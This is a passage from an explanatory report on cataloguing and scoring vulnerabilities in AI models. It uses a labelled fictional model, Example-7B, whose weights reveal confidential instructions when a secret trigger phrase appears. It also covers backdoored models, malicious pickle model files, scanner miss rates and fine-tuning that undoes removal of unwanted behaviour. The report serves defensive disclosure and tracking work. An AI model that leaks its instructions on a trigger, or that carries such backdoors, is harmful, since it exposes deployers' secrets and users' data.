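Other counts range from two records to thousands. *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes* (Moia, Meneses and Sanz) counts every CVE record for a set of libraries used with language models. Fluency Security (2025) used a very narrow definition, while Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* used a very broad one. Longpre and colleagues mention only two records related to machine learning, in a passage about how little the CVE programme has used MITRE's ATLAS framework.

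| Source | What it counted | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Records related to machine learning | 2 |
| Fluency Security | Confirmed AI-related records | 4 in 2024, 13 in part of 2025 |
| Maugeri | Attacks on AI, 2021–2025 | About 670 |
| Moia and colleagues | All records for 93 libraries, 2019–2024 | 719 |
| Maugeri | All AI-relevant records, 2021–2025 | About 2,000 |
| Trend Micro | AI-related records, broadly defined | 6,086 |

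None of these figures is a count of flawed weights. The 719 records in Moia and colleagues' study all concern program libraries, and 62% are of high or critical severity. Trend Micro's total includes 363 records about AI agents and 114 about the AI supply chain, which covers both package managers and sites that distribute models. Even Maugeri's narrower group could include prompt injection in an application like GitLab.

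CVE-2019-20634, which concerns Proofpoint's email filter, comes closer to a flaw in a model. The filter put its scores in message headers, so an attacker could collect enough of them to train a copy of its classifier, then use the copy to write messages that the real filter would let through. The record lists the filter as the affected product, and Proofpoint could hide the scores without retraining the classifier. This fits NVIDIA's account of model copying well.

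A record for Example-7B would have to name the model as the product. The rules require at least one affected product, a type of flaw, a description and a public reference, all of which the finder can supply. Choosing the type would be awkward because no CWE entry describes backdoored weights well. The reference has to be online by the time the record is published, so she or ExampleLab would need to publish an advisory by then.

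### Other places to record the flaw

If no CNA will assign an identifier, the finder can use another catalogue. Some of the main ones identify flaws in software packages, others identify events in which AI caused harm, and only a few identify models.

| Catalogue | Issuer | Scope | What an entry names | Number of entries | Latest known entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub advisories | GitHub | Software packages | A flaw and the affected versions | Over 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026 by August | 2026 |
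| OSV | Google | Open-source software | A flaw and the affected versions or commits | Hundreds of thousands | 2026 |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Flaws from the development of AI | A vulnerability or a report | 40 vulnerabilities | 2023 |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Publicly reported harms from AI | An event | More than 1,000 | 2026 |
| CVE-AI | ModelOriented | Adversarial tests of openly available models | A report on a model | No published total | Undated |
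| AI Risk Database | MITRE | Publicly available models | A risk in a named model | No published total | Undated |
| HiddenLayer advisories | HiddenLayer | Software used with AI | A flaw in a product | At least 25 | November 2025 or later |

Of these, GitHub assigns by far the most CVE identifiers. It is one of more than 530 CNAs, and Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) quotes GitHub's Madison Ficorilli as saying that the company's 2026 total was probably already a record for a CNA. GitHub's advisories and OSV are good places to record flaws in the software that loads models, because programs can match the entries against a list of installed packages. Neither was designed for a model whose fine-tunes and quantised copies have no version order.

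AVID suits the leak better, since it accepts flaws in AI systems and gives each one an identifier. However, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. That count excludes AVID's reports, which are a separate class of entry. A company checking a recent model still can't take much reassurance from finding no vulnerability entry for it.

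The AI Incident Database describes harm, so a leak that has only appeared in tests would not belong there. If someone used the leak to steal a company's passwords and the press reported it, the theft could have an entry. The finder could then link that entry to her record of the flaw, so that readers could see both the harm and how it happened.

Despite its name, CVE-AI isn't part of the CVE programme and doesn't assign CVE identifiers. ModelOriented's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* describes it as a collection of adversarial tests of openly available models, meant for developers, users and researchers. Contributors add reports to a public repository. According to ModelOriented's *How to add a model validation report?*, each report must name the model, the method and the results, but most are PDF files. A person can learn a lot from such a report, but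 a scanner would have trouble using it to identify the affected files.

MITRE's AI Risk Database comes closest to what the finder needs, because its reports point to individual models on Hugging Face. MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database* features a report on a jailbreak of Falcon-40b-instruct. Four other featured reports, all from Indiana University, list models under "Vulnerabilities in Linked Code". So even a catalogue organised by model contains many entries about software. The Falcon report shows a reasonable way to record a jailbreak, which is to name the model and the technique without claiming to have found a single repairable flaw.

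Security companies often use their own numbers for flaws that have no CVE identifier. According to *Risks in AI Models*, part of the documentation for Mend's scanning product, the company often gives newly found vulnerabilities a number starting with WS and malicious packages one starting with MSC. HiddenLayer, another security company, also publishes advisories on flaws without a CVE identifier. These numbers help each company's customers, but another company's scanner may use a different number for the same flaw or miss it.

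Some problems never get an identifier. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) studies security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers of affected projects talk about problems such as the attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. These discussions can warn people quickly, but only if they know which project's page to read.

Listing a model in several catalogues does no harm as long as the entries refer to each other. The finder of the leak should first ask for a CVE identifier and submit the leak to AVID in any case. The AVID entry gives her something stable to cite if the CNA refuses, and she can add the CVE identifier to it if the CNA later agrees.

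### Palo Alto Networks' proposal

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) proposes giving AI risks identifiers within the systems that security teams already use. The company argues that CVE has focused on vulnerabilities and left out malicious components, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It believes extending CVE and similar systems would be the fastest way to get people to adopt new standards. It also notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended using existing channels to share known AI vulnerabilities.

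The company overstates how much CVE excludes, since the rules permit identifiers for products that someone has made malicious, and the XZ Utils backdoor has one. But the rules only permit these identifiers, which is a weak basis for a catalogue, because one CNA might assign one to a backdoored model while another refused an almost identical case. A poisoned dataset is even harder to classify, because it may do no harm until someone trains a model on it.

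Palo Alto Networks sells security products, including some for AI, and would benefit if more AI flaws appeared in the databases that such products use. Its proposal is still compatible with much of NVIDIA's argument, since both companies regard a deliberately backdoored model as a harmful object that people need to track. They disagree mainly about how far CVE should go beyond software to track such models. A sensible compromise would be to change "may" to "should" for backdoored models and add a few worked examples, while continuing to leave out ordinary jailbreaks. The proposal isn't that detailed.

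### Less help from the US vulnerability database

An identifier doesn't guarantee that scanners will find the affected product. Many companies have long relied on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) to add severity scores and standard product lists to CVE records. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, calls this work "enrichment" and used to try to do it for every record.

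On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to enrich every CVE record. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but it couldn't clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024.

NIST now gives priority to three groups of records, according to SecurityWeek: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that counts as critical under a 2021 presidential order. NIST aims to enrich the first group within a day. All other records still appear in the database, but with the lowest priority and no date for enrichment. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CNA has already supplied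 one, and has moved most of the old backlog into a "Not Scheduled" category.

A record for Example-7B would probably have the lowest priority unless attackers were already exploiting the leak or a federal agency used the model. If it did, the CNA would have to supply the severity score and the list of affected products itself. This is a bigger problem for models than for most software. According to CVE Program notes, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the July forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to match flaws in software components to the products that contain them. It will be even harder to match a flaw in a model to its hundreds of renamed descendants.

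The finder can email NIST to ask for enrichment, but she shouldn't count on it, because NIST will schedule the work only if it has the resources. If she gives the CNA a complete list of affected files with the original report, the record will be usable from the day it appears.

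## Writing a record that covers a model and its descendants

The finder has to put what she knows about the leak into one record. People will read it to learn what the leak is and what to do about it, and scanning programs will search particular fields for names and versions they can match. The record also has to be useful to people who run any of Example-7B's roughly 430 known descendants, although she has tested only 60 of them.

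### The record, field by field

Here is a complete record for the leak. Its identifier begins with CVE-1900, a prefix the CVE Program's rules reserve for examples, so nobody should mistake the record for one of a real flaw.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-0042 |
| Aliases | ExampleLab advisory EL-3; the AVID entry, once it has a number |
| Layer | Weights |
| Weakness type | Reveals confidential instructions when a message contains a certain phrase; cause not yet known |
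| Affected files | Package URL with the commit hash; digests of the three weight files, the tokeniser and the chat template |
| Conditions | ExampleLab's chat template; confidential instructions before the user's message; the inference program, its version and the sampling settings |
| Test package | Version 1, with 200 messages that contain the phrase and 200 that don't; held by a coordinator while the phrase is secret |
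| Measured rate | With the phrase, 124 of 200 (62%, interval 55–68%); without it, 0 of 200 (interval 0–1.9%) |
| Derived models | About 430 known; 60 chosen at random and tested; 42 leak; results attached, with digests |
| Mitigation | Keep passwords and personal data out of the instructions; no repaired weights yet |
| Dates | Found 2 March; reported to ExampleLab 9 March; last tested 20 April; published 23 April |

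The weakness type is the hardest field to fill in. She could use CWE-200, which covers exposing sensitive information to someone who shouldn't have it, but that describes the result of the flaw, and she doesn't know its cause. Connor Mullaly of MITRE distinguishes this kind of impact from a root cause in the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025). Since August 2026 the CVE Program has let a CNA state that it lacks the information to determine the type, as long as it adds one when it can.

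### What CVE, OSV and AVID can hold

No existing format has a proper place for every field. The table compares the CVE format with those of OSV and AVID.

| Field | CVE | OSV | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases | As references | Yes | As references |
| Weakness type | Yes | Free-form data | Yes, from its own taxonomy |
| Repository and commit | Yes | Yes | Model name only |
| File digests | Description only | Free-form data | Description only |
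| Conditions | Yes | Description only | Description only |
| Test package | Link | Link | Link |
| Measured rate | Free-form metric | Free-form data | Yes |
| Status of each derived model | Affected, unaffected or unknown | Affected models only | Names, without a status |
| Mitigation | Yes | Description only | Description only |
| Dates | Yes | Publication and changes | Date of report |

*Open Source Vulnerability format* defines three kinds of link between records. An alias is another name for the same flaw, an upstream entry describes the flaw this one came from, and a related entry is about something similar. OSV can also give each affected package its own severity, which would suit descendants that leak at different rates.

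"Free-form data" in the table means a place where a database can store information in its own layout. People can read it, but another company's scanner won't recognize "124 of 200" as a failure rate. The finder could therefore store the full record as a file on her own page and link to it from all three catalogues.

She should still fill in the standard fields carefully. In a feedback session at the CVE Program workshop, participants called the list of affected products perhaps the most critical field and the most misunderstood. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, who tracks how completely CNAs fill in their records, said more than 85% supply severity scores and weakness types, but fewer supply software identifiers. For Example-7B, the identifiers matter more than the score because without them nobody can tell which files the record covers.

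### Why "all versions before 2.1" fails

Suppose version 2.0 of ExampleLab's model has the leak and version 2.1 fixes it. A software record would list all versions before 2.1 as affected. But another account may publish a fine-tune of version 2.0 as "LegalHelper 3.0", and a scanner that compares version numbers would classify it as safe.

OSV has a more flexible kind of range that doesn't need version numbers. It uses Git's record of which commit came from which, and *osv schema* defines one commit as earlier than another if it is a parent of it, however distant. Suppose i is the commit that introduced a flaw, f is the commit that fixed it, and x ≤ y means that x is y or one of its ancestors. Commit v is affected if

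i ≤ v and not f ≤ v

This works within ExampleLab's own repository but doesn't reach the other 430 models, whose repositories normally have separate histories.

A complete map of every model's parents would not solve the problem either. The rule assumes a descendant keeps the flaw until someone fixes it, but 18 of the 60 descendants the finder tested did not clearly leak, though nobody had fixed them. The rule would also treat a merge of 2.0 and 2.1 as fixed, even if the merge still leaked. OSV's other markers don't help, because both still need the versions to be in order. According to *osv-db*, one gives the last affected version and the other sets an upper limit to the range.

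### Listing models, naming an ancestor or publishing a test

The finder could list the affected models by their digests. A scanner can match digests exactly, and nobody has to know where a model came from. But if she lists only the 42 models that leaked in her tests, she leaves out roughly 210 to 300 other known descendants that probably leak too. If she lists all 430, she wrongly marks about 90 to 180 of them as affected. Either list also omits private models, descendants her search missed and any models uploaded after she publishes.

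A record can cover new and private models by naming an ancestor and a route of derivation. For example, "Example-7B and every quantised copy of it" would include a copy made next year. The accuracy of such a description depends on the route. Suppose the 60 tested models break down as follows.

| How the model was made | Tested | Leaked | Interval for the share that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 27 | 24 | 72–96% |
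| Fine-tune | 20 | 11 | 34–74% |
| Adapter | 7 | 5 | 36–92% |
| Merge | 6 | 2 | 10–70% |

A warning about quantised copies would be right most of the time, but six tests are too few to tell whether a warning about merges would be wrong more often than right. A model can also be derived in several steps, and the record has to describe all of them, because a 4-bit copy of a fine-tune that no longer has the leak will probably not leak either. Even then, many users can't tell whether a warning covers their model, because most models on Hugging Face don't list a parent.

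The third option is to publish the test so that anyone could check the exact model they use, even a private one, with their own chat template and settings. But this would reveal the trigger phrase. Most users would not run 400 prompts and interpret the result, and an ordinary scanner can't do it for them. Some of those who did would take a run without failures as proof that their model was safe.

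These weaknesses are different enough that the finder should use all three methods, with a fixed order of priority:

1. If a model's digests match a tested model, its test result applies.
2. If there is no match but the model descends from Example-7B, its status is "under investigation". The record gives the estimate for that route and explains how to request a test.
3. If the model's ancestry is unknown, the record makes no claim about it, and the owner can ask for a test.

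A test result always takes priority over a guess based on the model's ancestry. A scanner could apply the first rule today if the digests were in a format it could read. The second rule needs lineage data that is often missing, but a company that fine-tuned Example-7B itself will know the rule applies.

### Status values for models

VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a format in which suppliers state whether a known flaw affects their product. The four statuses are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A supplier who chooses "not affected" has to give a reason, such as that the product doesn't contain the faulty code. The statuses work for models if the finder defines each one in terms of evidence.

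| Status | When to use it for Example-7B's descendants |
|---|---|
| Affected | The interval for the leak rate with the phrase lies entirely above the interval without it |
| Not affected | There is a reason beyond a clean test, such as proof that the model doesn't descend from Example-7B and passes the test too |
| Fixed | Someone deliberately repaired this model, and it passes the test |
| Under investigation | Nobody has tested the model, or the result is unclear |

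None of these statuses fits a fine-tune that never leaked in 200 trials. "Not affected" is too strong, "fixed" implies a repair that nobody made, and "under investigation" leaves out a useful result. She could add a fifth status, "not detected", which must come with the number of trials. A program that supports only the original four should treat it as "under investigation".

Suppose that, of the 18 tested models that did not clearly leak, 15 had no failures and three leaked once or twice. The finder would then list 42 descendants as affected, 15 as not detected, 373 as under investigation and none as fixed. CVE Program rules allow for the large group under investigation. A CNA can mark a product as "unknown" and should normally resolve this within a reasonable time, but the status may be permanent if nobody has investigated a product suspected of being affected.

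If an adapter suppresses the leak, the adapter's status applies only while it is loaded. A hosting service that filters out the trigger phrase could describe its service as "not affected", since existing protection is a valid reason under VEX, but the weights it runs are still affected. The host should therefore record a separate status for its service and leave the model's status unchanged.

Someone also has to enter these statuses. CVE Board minutes from August 2025 record that the CVE format had no fields for a flaw that one product inherits from another, or for VEX-like statuses. The CVE Program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot* (2026) describes a workaround that the programme has since tried. A supplier whose product uses a flawed component can add a section to the component's CVE record stating whether its own product is affected. It can also link to a VEX file elsewhere. The production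 phase was due to run from April to July 2026, followed by a review. The listed participants include Microsoft, Red Hat and Siemens.

The reasoning behind the pilot also applies to models. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) notes that a flawed component may affect the products that include it differently, depending on how people build, configure and use them. Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* presents the new section as a further extension of the data CISA already adds to CVE records.

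The objection to the pilot may apply even more strongly to models. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, complained that the people behind a draft of the idea were thinking of five to ten dependent products per record. He wrote that the number could be in the tens or hundreds of thousands for curl or the Linux kernel. A record could hold Example-7B's 430 known descendants, but a flaw in a popular Qwen model might involve many thousands.

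The pilot was also open only to suppliers that are CNAs, and hardly any hobbyists are. A coordinator or a hub would need to maintain the finder's list for them. Linking to an outside file seems better here, because the maintainer can add a model without editing the CVE record each time.

### One identifier or 301

Suppose further tests show that 300 of Example-7B's descendants are affected. The CNA then has to decide whether the leak gets one identifier or 301. The CVE Program's counting rules use two tests, which can give different results for models.

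One test is whether flaws are independently fixable, which roughly means that someone could fix one without fixing the other. If they are, the CNA should assign them different identifiers. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign only one. The other test applies when a single flaw affects several products. If the products share the vulnerable code, the CNA must not assign more than one identifier. If they don't share it, or if the CNA can't tell, it should assign a different one to each product.

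The case for 301 is that the models don't share anything. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so any faulty part of Example-7B may be altered in its descendants. ExampleLab can repair its own model without repairing the others, and each publisher has to repair its own. A fine-tune may also leak at a different rate and need a different repair. If a CNA is unsure whether altered weights count as shared code, the rule favours separate identifiers.

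The argument for a single identifier is that all 301 models got the leak from the same place. Forks of an ordinary program share an identifier when they contain the same vulnerable code, even though they too have to be repaired one by one. The argument is especially clear for an adapter, because anyone who uses it loads Example-7B's own weights. A single identifier also lets a company ask a supplier about the leak without first working out which of 301 numbers applies to the supplier's model.

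Giving each derivative its own identifier would also overwhelm the CVE system. According to the CVE Program workshop summaries, the programme published 46,959 records in the year before October 2025. If all 134,553 declared Qwen derivatives inherited one flaw, recording it separately for each would take almost three times that many records.

One identifier is better, although the word "code" in the sharing rule leaves more doubt about this than it should. The programme could remove that doubt by stating that inherited weights count as shared code even after someone has altered them. Until then, a CNA that starts with one identifier can correct a mistake more easily. The rules let it split the record later by assigning new identifiers to some of the models, whereas merging 301 identifiers into one would require it to reject 300 published records.

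Some flaws in derived models should still get their own identifiers. A new flaw in a fine-tune needs one because fixing Example-7B's leak wouldn't remove it. A distilled student that learned to leak from Example-7B's answers is harder to classify. It contains none of Example-7B's weights, so the sharing rule suggests a second identifier, and the two records should refer to each other. If the finder later learns that the leak began in Old-7B, the original identifier can stay, but the CNA should add Old-7B to the affected products and correct the flaw's stated origin.

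### Scoring a loader flaw and a leak

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the base score depends on 11 choices, written as a line of abbreviations called a vector. Five describe the attack: where it can come from (AV), how hard it is to get past defences (AC), whether it needs special conditions (AT), what access the attacker must already have (PR), and whether a user has to do something (UI). The rest describe the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA) and of other systems (SC, SI and SA).

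Take CVE-2025-32434, the PyTorch flaw that let a model file run commands even with the safe loading option on. One reasonable vector says that the attack can come over a network (AV:N), is not complex (AC:L), and needs no special conditions (AT:N), prior access (PR:N) or user action (UI:N). It rates all three kinds of damage as high (H) for the vulnerable system and as none (N) for other systems. The score is 9.3, the same as GitHub's. Another scorer could argue that the attack is local (AV:L) and needs a user to act (UI:A), because somebody has to load the file on their own machine. Those changes lower the score to 8.4 and the severity from "critical" to "high". Both scorers would still agree that an attacker can take over the user's account, and an administrator would update PyTorch in either case.

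The leak in Example-7B could have this vector:

`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:L/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

That scores 6.9, but the value of VC, the loss of confidentiality, is little more than a guess, because it depends on what the company writing the instructions puts in them. The table shows how the score changes with the application.

| Application | Changes to the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
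| Public chatbot with mildly sensitive instructions | None | 6.9 |
| The same, if the scorer counts having secrets in the instructions as a special condition | AT:P | 6.3 |
| Public chatbot with a customer's records in its instructions | VC:H | 8.7 |
| The same, if the scorer counts having secrets in the instructions as a special condition | AT:P, VC:H | 8.2 |
| Private copy whose user wrote the instructions | VC:N | 0 |

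All five scores describe the same weights. Software libraries have a similar problem, and CVSS guidance for them is to assume a reasonable worst case. That gives 8.7 for Example-7B, or 8.2 with AT:P. This policy is consistent, but language models have so many uses that the worst case is nearly always serious, so most leaks of this kind would get much the same score.

The vector also has no place for the failure rate. Example-7B leaked on 62 of 100 prompts and its 4-bit copy on 9, yet both could have the same vector. Equal scores may be reasonable if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten different messages on the 4-bit copy has a 61% chance of at least one leak. But the scores would not show that an application that blocks users after two suspicious messages would be much safer with the 4-bit copy.

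The CVE Program says suppliers are meant to reassess CVSS scores for their own products, but speakers at its workshop said many organisations use the base score that the CNA first published. SAPinsider says the supplier's score carries more weight now that NIST has cut back on routine scoring. The finder should therefore publish the vector with the application she assumed, and explain what would raise or lower the score.

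OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scheme for scoring AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a summary of the scheme, version 0.8 of March 2026 starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors for AI agents, such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. These factors would distinguish a company that runs Example-7B in a chat window from one that lets it send email, though CVSS might score the two alike.

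Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* presents the earlier version 0.5 as a complement to CVSS for systems that act autonomously. The company Precize, which offers a guide to that version, lists other factors, including a model's resistance to manipulation and the sensitivity of its data. The measured leak rate of 62% could inform a score for resistance, though two scorers might convert it into different numbers.

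The weights given to such factors also affect the score. The *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, an early draft, weights ordinary base metrics at 0.25, AI-specific metrics at 0.45 and impact at 0.30. In a weighted sum, two scorers who differ by four points on the AI-specific part would differ by 1.8 points overall, enough to turn a "medium" flaw into a "high" one.

The finder can't supply most of the information needed for an AIVSS score, because she doesn't know what tools or independence each company gives its copy of Example-7B. A company that builds an agent on the model can combine those details with the conditions and failure rates in her record to calculate its own score.

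## Warning users, repairing copies and keeping the record current

The finder has published her record, but many people who need it will never look for it. Someone who downloaded Example-7B last year has no reason to visit its page again, and someone who uses the model inside another product may not know its name. Warnings mostly reach people through labels from the hub's scanners, notices on model pages, and programs that compare a company's list of models with a catalogue.

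### Scanner labels and page notices

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results beside them. In October 2024 it supplemented its own scanner with Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, and it later added a scanner from the software company JFrog. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced that its results would appear there too.

Guardian's findings go into Insights DB, a public database. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* presents the database as the company's own, so its ownership has changed. It classifies models as "Safe", "Suspicious" or "Unsafe". Each entry covers one commit and gives a code for each kind of threat, such as PAIT-PYTCH-100 for a PyTorch file that runs code while loading. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, by April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000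 issues in 51,700 models.

That makes Insights DB far larger than AVID, which has 40 vulnerabilities, but it covers a narrower range of flaws. The scanner looks for dangerous code in a model's files and dangerous operations in its structure, but it doesn't send the model hundreds of prompts and count the failures. Example-7B's weights are in safetensors files, which can't run code, so the model could be labelled "Safe" and still reveal its instructions to anyone who types the phrase.

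ExampleLab should therefore put a notice at the top of its model page with the identifier, the affected commit and advice to keep passwords out of the instructions. The notice won't appear on the pages of the 430 descendants, but Hugging Face could add one wherever an uploader has declared Example-7B as the base, such as "The base model has a known leak. Nobody has tested this copy." The warning would be worth reading, since 42 of the 60 descendants in the finder's sample leaked, but models without a lineage tag wouldn't get it.

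Page notices also don't reach people who download models through a program and never open the page. Protect AI complained in 2024 that the hub gave such programs no warning about flagged files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes the same gap and recommends that the hub's download function show a warning, or ask for approval, before it fetches a flagged model.

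### How often the scanners are wrong

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested several scanners on 252 harmless and 84 malicious model files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 16 of the harmless files and missed five of the malicious ones. ModelAudit missed only two malicious files but flagged 91 harmless ones. Ali and Case's own tool, which runs a model and monitors what it does to the computer, raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. Of those 37 files, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of the 23 only printed text, so part of the disagreement between scanners depends on whether a harmless demonstration counts as malicious.

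False alarms are a bigger problem on a real hub, where malicious files are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pickle files are malicious. At the rates above, PickleScan would catch about nine of them and flag more than 600 harmless files. *DITTO* inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe in its sample of popular repositories and found them all harmless. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO image-recognition models, which use an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. PickleScan flagged about a quarter of the harmless files in the same study, but nearly all of those had no scan result from the hub, so the rate may not be typical.

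Scanners also miss real attacks. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of them. The 41 include only models that Ali and Case's tool detected, so the true shares could differ. One of the models, which gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, went undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times by the time they found it.

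*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face shows the most severe label when its scanners disagree. This catches more malicious files but also keeps every scanner's false alarms. The study found harmless models with custom code labelled "Unsafe". It also found that malicious test files in a format no scanner supported were labelled "Safe", when "Not scanned" would have been accurate.

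Two scanners can read the same file correctly and still label it differently. Protect AI flags any code that runs, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a second check of whether the code is malicious, and warns that JFrog may flag models that Hugging Face doesn't, and vice versa. JFrog claims in its marketing that its method removes 96% of the false alarms on the Hugging Face hub. Anyone who copies a scanner's finding into a catalogue should therefore record the scanner, the date and the commit, and have a person inspect the file before calling the model malicious.

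### Matching the record against a company's models

If a company keeps an inventory of its models, perhaps as AI bills of materials, a program can compare the inventory with new records every night, so the company doesn't have to rely on staff reading model pages. The program can match models by digest or, if the company has fine-tuned Example-7B itself, by the base model and its commit.

Programmers already have tools, such as pip-audit, npm audit and Dependabot, that compare a project's software packages with published advisories and warn the developer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the equivalents for models either don't exist or are immature. JFrog offers its customers a partial equivalent, with a catalogue in which a company can manage and approve models, and a scanner that checks public models every few hours. The scanner checks for malicious code, though, so the company would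 have to add the finder's record to its own matching rules.

### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues measured how far flagged models spread. They took the 16,977 models that Insights DB listed as vulnerable in January 2026 and searched for their exact names in public code on GitHub. They also looked for software packages built from that code, for models that declared a flagged model as their base, and for Spaces, which are small web applications hosted on Hugging Face. (Protect AI had already counted 51,700 models with issues in 2025, so the smaller set may leave out those that were merely suspicious.)

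| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Declared descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants, of which 43 were also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

The researchers' main example is a model they call lxyuan/distilbert-student, which judges whether text is positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and Insights DB flags it for running code when someone loads it. The researchers found its name in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Five repositories shipped it in container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The model had 24 declared descendants, with 11,925 downloads between them. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the others still used PyTorch's `.bin` format,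 which can contain pickle instructions.

The numbers measure how widely people use flagged models, not how many users are in danger. Nguyen and colleagues write that the hub's scanner identified lxyuan's model as "confirmed malicious", but that label is automatic and comes from a company that flags code whatever its purpose. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also notes that code found in model weights is not always malicious. To confirm an attack, someone would have to open the file and work out what the code does. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their figures measure possible exposure and don't imply that anyone has exploited these models.

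Code can also mention a model without loading it. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. To study how developers use these models, Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 817 of the 5,040 repositories. Some of the excluded repositories probably use the models from another programming language. The search also missed private code and programs that build a model's name while running, so the true number of users could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

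The researchers searched the Python code for calls that load a flagged model in a way that could trigger its particular flaw. They found 554 and judged 553 unprotected. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or disabled a safe option. Omitting it is not always dangerous, because PyTorch has turned its safe option on by default since version 2.6, and Hugging Face's Transformers library normally chooses a safetensors file if the repository has one. A reader can't tell from the code which version a user has installed. The stronger finding is that none of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's digest or origin, so these developers would not have noticed if someone had swapped the files.

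The evidence on descendants is weaker still. A malicious instruction in a pickle file is separate from the weights. Someone who fine-tunes the model runs the instruction when she loads that file, but she then saves the new weights in a new file, which normally doesn't contain the instruction. The 20 descendants that still use `.bin` therefore share a risky format with lxyuan's model, but may have nothing else wrong with them. Nguyen and colleagues report that several triggered warnings about pickle imports, which suggests that the flaw may have spread but doesn't prove it.

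Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so the absence of a flag means little. Scanning the rest might raise the total of 43 flagged descendants, and checking the flags by hand might lower it. The 419 descendants include only models whose uploaders filled in the base model field, and a search of Hugging Face's tags would not find copies in other catalogues. Spark NLP (2025), a text-processing library, offers one possible copy, a repackaged model whose name starts with the full name of lxyuan's model. The library credits it to another uploader, Lyubka, and nobody has verified that the two models are related.

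### What each repair leaves behind

The right repair depends on which part of the model has the flaw. Updating the loader is the easiest repair, but the old version stays in use wherever nobody installs the update. Container images are a particular problem because each has its own copy of the loader, which doesn't change when the host machine is updated. Malicious files also stay online and can still harm anyone who opens them with an old loader.

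If the flaw is in a pickle file, the publisher can convert the weights to safetensors and delete the original. Git keeps the deleted file in the repository's history, so a program that downloads the old commit will still get it. Fixing a commit hash in code protects users from an attacker who takes over the account, but they won't receive the safe file until they change the hash. The notice should therefore give both the old and new hashes.

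For Example-7B, ExampleLab has to change the weights themselves. It could train the existing model further until it stops leaking, or remove the cause from the training data and repeat the affected stage of training. Further training is cheaper but may only hide the behaviour. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning designed to restore an unwanted behaviour can undo the best current removal methods within dozens of steps. Methods designed to resist such fine-tuning have so far lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests. Most of that research concerns dangerous knowledge and refusals, so a leak might behave differently. The finder should still test ExampleLab's new weights before and after a short fine-tune on harmless data.

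Even a perfect new version of a model does not change existing copies of the old one or the models derived from it. How much work the publisher of a derived model then has to do depends on how they made it.

| Derived model | How to repair it from ExampleLab's new weights |
|---|---|
| Re-upload | Replace the files |
| Quantised copy | Run the conversion again |
| Adapter | Load it with the new weights, and retrain it if it works badly |
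| Fine-tune | Repeat the training from the new weights, or try the shortcut below |
| Merge | Repair any other parent that leaks, then merge again |

The shortcut for a fine-tune is to add ExampleLab's change to it without repeating the training. If the weights are F for the fine-tune, O for the old Example-7B and N for the new one, the publisher computes

F + (N − O)

This might work if ExampleLab made a small change to the old weights. If it retrained the model from scratch, N − O is mostly the difference between two unrelated sets of weights, and adding it would probably ruin the fine-tune. In either case, the publisher has to run the test package on the result and check that the model still performs its intended task.

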